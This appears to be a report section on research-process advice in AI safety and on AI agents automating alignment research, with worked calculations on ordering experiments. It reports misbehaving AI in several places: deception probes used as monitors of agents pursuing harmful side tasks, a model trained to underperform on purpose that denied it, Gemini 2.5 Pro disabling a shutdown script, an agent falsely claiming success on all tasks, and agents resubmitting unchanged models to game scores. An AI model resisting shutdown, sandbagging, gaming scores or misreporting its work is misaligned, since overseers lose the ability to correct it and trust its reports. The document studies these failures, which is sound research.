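The probe did better as a monitor for AI agents with a harmful side task. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the harmful steps than any of the baselines. For one agent, it flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a separate language model that read the transcript. The agents had been instructed to pursue the side task, so this result does not show that a probe would catch a model that misbehaves unprompted. Still, the same probe could pass or fail depending on which use the researcher had named on the first day.

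The probe also had an ambiguous failure, scoring only 63% on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal when it denied having it, and the score rose to 93% when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after seeing the result, and a researcher could excuse almost any failed lie detector by saying that the model wasn't lying. The stopping rule should therefore include the test of what a model believes.

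### What practising researchers advise

Several well-known safety researchers give advice close to Steinhardt's, and a course by MAIA, an MIT group, recommends his essay alongside theirs. In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, links to the essay and recommends choosing experiments by "information gain per unit time". He looks for the quickest and dirtiest experiment that would show a direction is doomed.

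Perez recommends testing an idea first by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models by hand, then by adding examples to the prompt, then by sampling many answers and picking the best, then by fine-tuning a model, and by using reinforcement learning only as a last resort. In the probe project, an hour of chatting with a few models might settle whether they ever state known falsehoods, before the researcher spends three days on a proper search. Perez also keeps most experiments under about 16 hours, so that they can run overnight and their results can guide the next day's work.

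*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying simple methods first and gives an example in which one was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's reasoning instead of studying its activations, and the reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

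Nanda and Perez both cite Steinhardt, and the DeepMind team thanks him for influencing its views, so the agreement among these sources is not independent support for his advice. All of them are successful researchers describing what worked for them, and none compares people who follow the advice with people who don't.

Nanda differs from Steinhardt most over what to do before there is a plan. Steinhardt's method starts with a project already divided into parts. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda puts a stage of exploration before any hypothesis. A researcher at this stage might ask what changes inside a model when it says something false, run many small experiments and look at the data in different ways. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step.

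This stage fills a gap in the framework, which takes the list of parts as given. Nanda writes in *My Research Process* that researchers should usually assign most of their probability to explanations they have not considered yet. Someone who filled in the table above on their first day in a new field might list the wrong five parts, even if they then ordered them correctly.

Exploration can also go on too long, so the DeepMind team sets a time limit. It aims to get a good signal within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and drops the direction if there are no promising results. If a researcher hasn't found a concrete task to validate their insights but wants more time, they should extend only once, with a second time limit. The first three parts of the probe project take eight days, so the researcher could finish them within the initial two weeks.

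Nanda also considers it "generally overkill" to put explicit numbers on everything, though he finds it useful to ask which of two hypotheses made an observation more likely. This is only a small disagreement when it comes to ordering the parts of a project, since rough numbers usually give nearly the same order as precise ones. He suggests writing a plan with time estimates but spending no more than a few hours on it.

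Perez is more positive about failures than Steinhardt. He tells researchers that "every experiment is a win" if they learn from it, and that there is almost always another interesting direction to pursue. This view is good for morale, and it is more accurate when an experiment is designed to answer a specific question. But if any result can count as progress, it is harder to stop, so researchers still need a rule for which results end the project.

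The practitioners differ most on how to choose a project. Perez's tips don't cover this, but in an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, he says he doesn't have particularly strong intuitions about what matters in alignment. He takes an area other people consider important, such as whether models know they are being tested, and tries something.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes starting with a story of how research could make advanced AI go well, choosing a goal within that story (a "North Star"), and finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards it (a "proxy task"). For the probe project, the goal might be to catch a model that deceives its developer, and the proxy task might be to catch models that have learned to hide a goal.

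A proxy task is only useful if success on it would convince the researcher that they had made progress towards the real goal. The DeepMind team says it learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders, which it later gave lower priority. It spent six months improving the autoencoders on measures such as how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, but learned little about whether they would make models easier to understand.

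### Whether relevance is too speculative to estimate

The 0.5 for relevance is the least reliable number in the plan. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to, even after working them out. The commenter fears that asking for such predictions steers people away from important science. Nanda himself told 80,000 Hours that predicting the future is hard, and that he is most convinced by the general argument that understanding a dangerous thing probably makes people safer.

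The order of the parts doesn't depend much on the estimated chance of relevance. Relevance should be checked first unless the researcher is more than about 87% sure of it, because the check takes only a day. Checking early also limits the time lost to a bad guess. If the true chance of relevance is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the time per success rises from 121 days to 216 for a researcher who checks first, and from 194 days to 971 for one who never checks.

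These figures assume that a day of questions gives the right answer. Suppose instead that relevant projects pass the check 90% of the time and irrelevant ones 50% of the time. The time per success is then 178 days if the chance of relevance is 0.5, and 715 if it is 0.1. The check is still worthwhile, but it gives far less protection.

So the objection is weak when the question is whether a developer would use a cheap monitor next year, because the researcher can ask the developer. It is much stronger when the benefit depends on AI systems that nobody has built. Interviews can't settle that, and a researcher who rates one project's relevance at 0.05 and another's at 0.1 has no good reason to prefer the second. It is more honest to treat the two as equally relevant and choose by the parts that someone can test. Perez's approach comes close to this, but it relies on other people having judged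 the areas sensibly, and if everyone followed it, they would all join the same few areas.

Asking what a developer would use also favours projects with an early and visible payoff. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the DeepMind team's approach, argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and a metric side by side, because the metric ends up displacing the understanding. A project that aims at basic understanding should probably start by testing a different question, such as whether its explanation predicts something that simpler explanations get wrong. The researcher can test that without forecasting how the explanation will be useful.

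The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much priority to give it. The team wants some of the field to work that way, but expects too many people to choose it because researchers enjoy it. However, it finds it hard to tell whether the most ambitious kind of interpretability is overcrowded.

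## What changes when AI agents run the experiments

The best order for the parts of a research project may change when an AI agent runs the experiments, because agents shorten some parts far more than others. A *research agent*, an AI system that carries out research tasks such as writing code and running experiments, can train a model overnight, but it can't do much to shorten a conversation with a developer about whether a probe would be useful.

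In the three-part project, the best order was the measure (2 days), the training method (5 days) and the data set (10 days), at 9.0 days on average. Suppose an agent cuts the training from 5 days to half a day and changes nothing else (the numbers in this section's worked examples are invented). The old order now takes

2 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 10 = 5.9 days

and starting with the training takes

0.5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.35 × 10 = 5.0 days.

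The training method's failure ratio has risen from 0.10 to 1.0 per day, well above the measure's 0.15. Cutting the training time to just under 3.3 days would have been enough to change the order.

Agents can also change the order in which rival ideas should be tried. Of the three ways to stop a model from flattering its users, the new training method came last because it took 10 days. If an agent cuts that to 2 days, the method's success probability per day rises from 0.07 to 0.35, so it should go first. The search then takes 3.3 days on average, compared with 5.0 in the old order.

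Both calculations depend on which kind of time is scarce. A researcher with a deadline should count elapsed time, but one who can do other work while the agent runs should count only the hours spent describing the task, answering the agent's questions and checking the result.

### Cheap pilots and wrong results

Speed also makes poor pilots worth running. A pilot that passed 70% of infeasible cases was not worth running when it took a day, because it saved only half a day before subtracting its running time. It becomes worthwhile if an agent can run it in a tenth of a day. But an agent may run it less carefully, which can cancel the benefit. The table uses the same 10-day part as before, with a 0.5 chance of working and a value of 30 days if it works.

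| Who runs the pilot | Feasible cases that pass | Infeasible cases that pass | Days | Net saving in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 90% | 70% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Agent, equally accurate | 90% | 70% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Agent, more false alarms | 85% | 70% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Agent, more false passes | 90% | 80% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Agent, with a check that finds nothing | 90% | 70% | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Agent, with a check that catches most false passes | 90% | 20% | 0.6 | 2.4 |

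In the third and fourth rows, a pilot would save no time even if it took no time to run. Half a day of checking takes five times as long as the pilot, but is well worth doing if it catches most of the false passes.

### Why checking can become the slowest part

Suppose an experiment takes 5 days to run and half a day to check. An agent that runs it in half a day cuts the total from 5.5 days to 1 day, half of which is checking. If checking instead takes 3 days because the researcher has to understand code they didn't write, the training method in the three-part project takes 3.5 days. Its failure ratio is then 0.143 per day, so the measure should go first again.

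If each result takes two hours to check, one person can check four in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to work on them. Agents relieve that shortage only to the extent that people can trust the results they report.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. These errors are slow to find because a program that only looks for each number in the agent's files accepts almost all of them. A stricter program that traces each number to its source was rarely wrong when it certified a claim, but most of the claims it couldn't certify were traceable too, so somebody still has to look through those.

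Asking the agent whether it succeeded, or asking another model to review its paper, is quicker but less reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight tasks, though none passed verification. The survey also cites audits in which automated reviewers gave papers written by language models overly high scores.

When experiments are easy to run, more methods also appear to work by chance, as happens when many groups try the same approach. If 150 useless methods each have a 2% chance of appearing to work, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The researcher can guard against this by retesting the selected method on data that wasn't used to select it.

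That remedy needs a test that people trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such test, so agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then be confident in wrong results, which is worse than a visible failure.

### When agents have a score to improve

Agents do best when a program can score each attempt. Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 5 on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was part of a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the main experiments, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

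Each agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its first choice. After another model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the team applied its selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

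For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this comparison as a direct contest. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while each agent figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The comparison is better evidence about the value of fast feedback than about who has better ideas. Picking the right method first matters much less when an experiment takes half an hour.

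The team also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups had read the same human literature, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach.

The study is also a developer's account of its own system, and its automatic checks had gaps. The test for lost abilities rejected a method only if the loss was clearly larger than chance would explain. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every method passed.

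A monitoring model flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, though the monitor may have missed other cheating.

### When agents have to decide what counts as an answer

The same Claude model did badly on more open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing time for experiments.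 The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug and a deadline extension. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. The agents began with the most ambitious ones, tested them on small artificial or hand-picked data sets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work.

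This kind of de-risking rejects far too many feasible ideas, which does the most harm when an idea is valuable. Suppose that success on the 10-day part is worth 100 days, and that a hasty pilot passes half of the feasible ideas and a tenth of the infeasible ones. Acting on the pilot's result saves 4.5 days of wasted work on average but loses 22.5 days of value, so the researcher is 18 days worse off even if the pilot takes no time. The agents could have run larger tests, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

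Automated reviews also raised many of the authors' objections, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again. Kirgis and colleagues had set a minimum time for exploration, but a second agent could waive it. A stopping rule for an agent may therefore need a program or a person to enforce it.

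Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software and saw similar failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days. Their study and Chen's both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone can't explain why the results differ. The remaining explanations are the type of task and the way each team set up its agents.

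### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI describes agents in everyday use, where researchers can correct them along the way. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this OpenAI means a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that the claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics.

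By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. According to an automated classifier, the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

When a task needs an intervention, the researcher has to notice the problem, understand it and redirect the agent. OpenAI doesn't report how long this takes, so nobody can calculate from its figures how much human time the agents save. The 3.1 agent-workdays also don't mean three times as much research. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

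### How an automated system chooses its next experiment

The ranking method that Foster and colleagues built at Meta is one of the few cases where the whole selection rule is public. They added it to an agent called AIRA-dojo, which has 24 hours on one graphics processor to write the best program it can for a machine learning task. In each round, the system

1. takes the program with the best validation score so far
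2. writes 15 modified versions without running them
3. in one variant, runs pilots of up to five minutes, for example with less data or fewer passes through it
4. compares the versions in pairs, in a knockout tournament judged by a language model that also sees earlier programs and their scores
5. runs only the winner in full and records its score.

Adding pilots raised the average benchmark score from 0.711 to 0.729, compared with 0.684 for a random choice. Running all 15 versions each time and counting only the winner's time gave 0.748, so ranking with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain over a random choice. With or without pilots, the system reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. But a guided run beat an unguided one on the same task only about 59% of the time.

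Longer pilots improved selection only slightly. In separate tests on pairs of programs, the system picked the better one 78.5% of the time with five minutes of pilots, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Foster and colleagues kept the five-minute limit because pilots and full experiments shared the same time budget. As a rough guide, if each comparison is right 78.5% of the time, the best of the 15 versions has a 38% chance of surviving four rounds, compared with a 7% chance of being picked at random.

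The index rules for human researchers score each idea separately, accounting for its cost and the option of stopping. The tournament only picks a winner, which can change when the competing ideas change. The system also always builds on the best program so far, with no bonus for directions it has hardly tried, so it could neglect a program that scores poorly now but would lead to something better.

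The judge partly makes up for this. While developing it, Foster and colleagues tested whether it could pick the version that led to the best later program, but their data came from searches that had already favoured versions with high early scores. The judge can also use one result to reassess related ideas, whereas the Gittins index is optimal only if work on one idea reveals nothing about the others. There is no proof that the tournament is optimal, and Foster and colleagues tested it with only one agent, one language model and one benchmark.

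### Whether choosing ideas remains a human task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can choose experiments well. To separate the choice of experiments from the programming, it used the same coding agent to carry out every proposal, whether from a model or a person. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data, allowed 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task.

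Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The skill may also be trainable. *Scientist World* (2026) reports that a small model rewarded only for real experimental outcomes learned to propose ideas that matched those of leading models in a typical unfamiliar setting.

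However, every TasteVal task came with a problem to solve and a score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

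None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks may not have required originality, so this finding doesn't prove that models lack it.

Giving a model more time to think seemed to encourage habits in line with Steinhardt's approach. When Jaffe and Sherburn stopped Claude Opus 5.0 from sitting idle while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would end an experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so efficiency may not have improved.

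*rTaste* (2026) tests something closer to de-risking. Six models each propose five inexpensive first experiments for a research direction, and three language models audit the proposals. About three in five proposals from the four larger models passed the audit, compared with one in five from the two smaller ones. *rTaste* describes judging what to try first as the step that researchers have not yet delegated. However, it is uncertain how well the auditing models judge this, and a proposal can pass the audit without being what a human expert would try.

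*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the opposing view. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the work that research communities went on to publish. The models fell well short of human researchers, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. But the comparison measures how closely proposals resemble human choices, so a good idea that nobody else was pursuing would score badly, even though such ideas can be especially useful to a crowded field.

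*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) separates choosing a direction from forecasting results, which explains some of the disagreement. A model may predict well which of two training methods will score higher without a good basis for judging whether the score matters. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write, and people still set the priorities. Fortune describes the company's goal for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions.

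A researcher can already divide the work this way. In the probe project, an agent could try dozens of probe designs and use each result to choose the next experiment, because a program can score the designs. The researcher should decide whether the labels are trustworthy, since mistakes in them would make the agent's scores unreliable. Talking to a developer about relevance would still take a day, and it should still come first unless the agent speeds up another part of the project enough to reveal a failure sooner.
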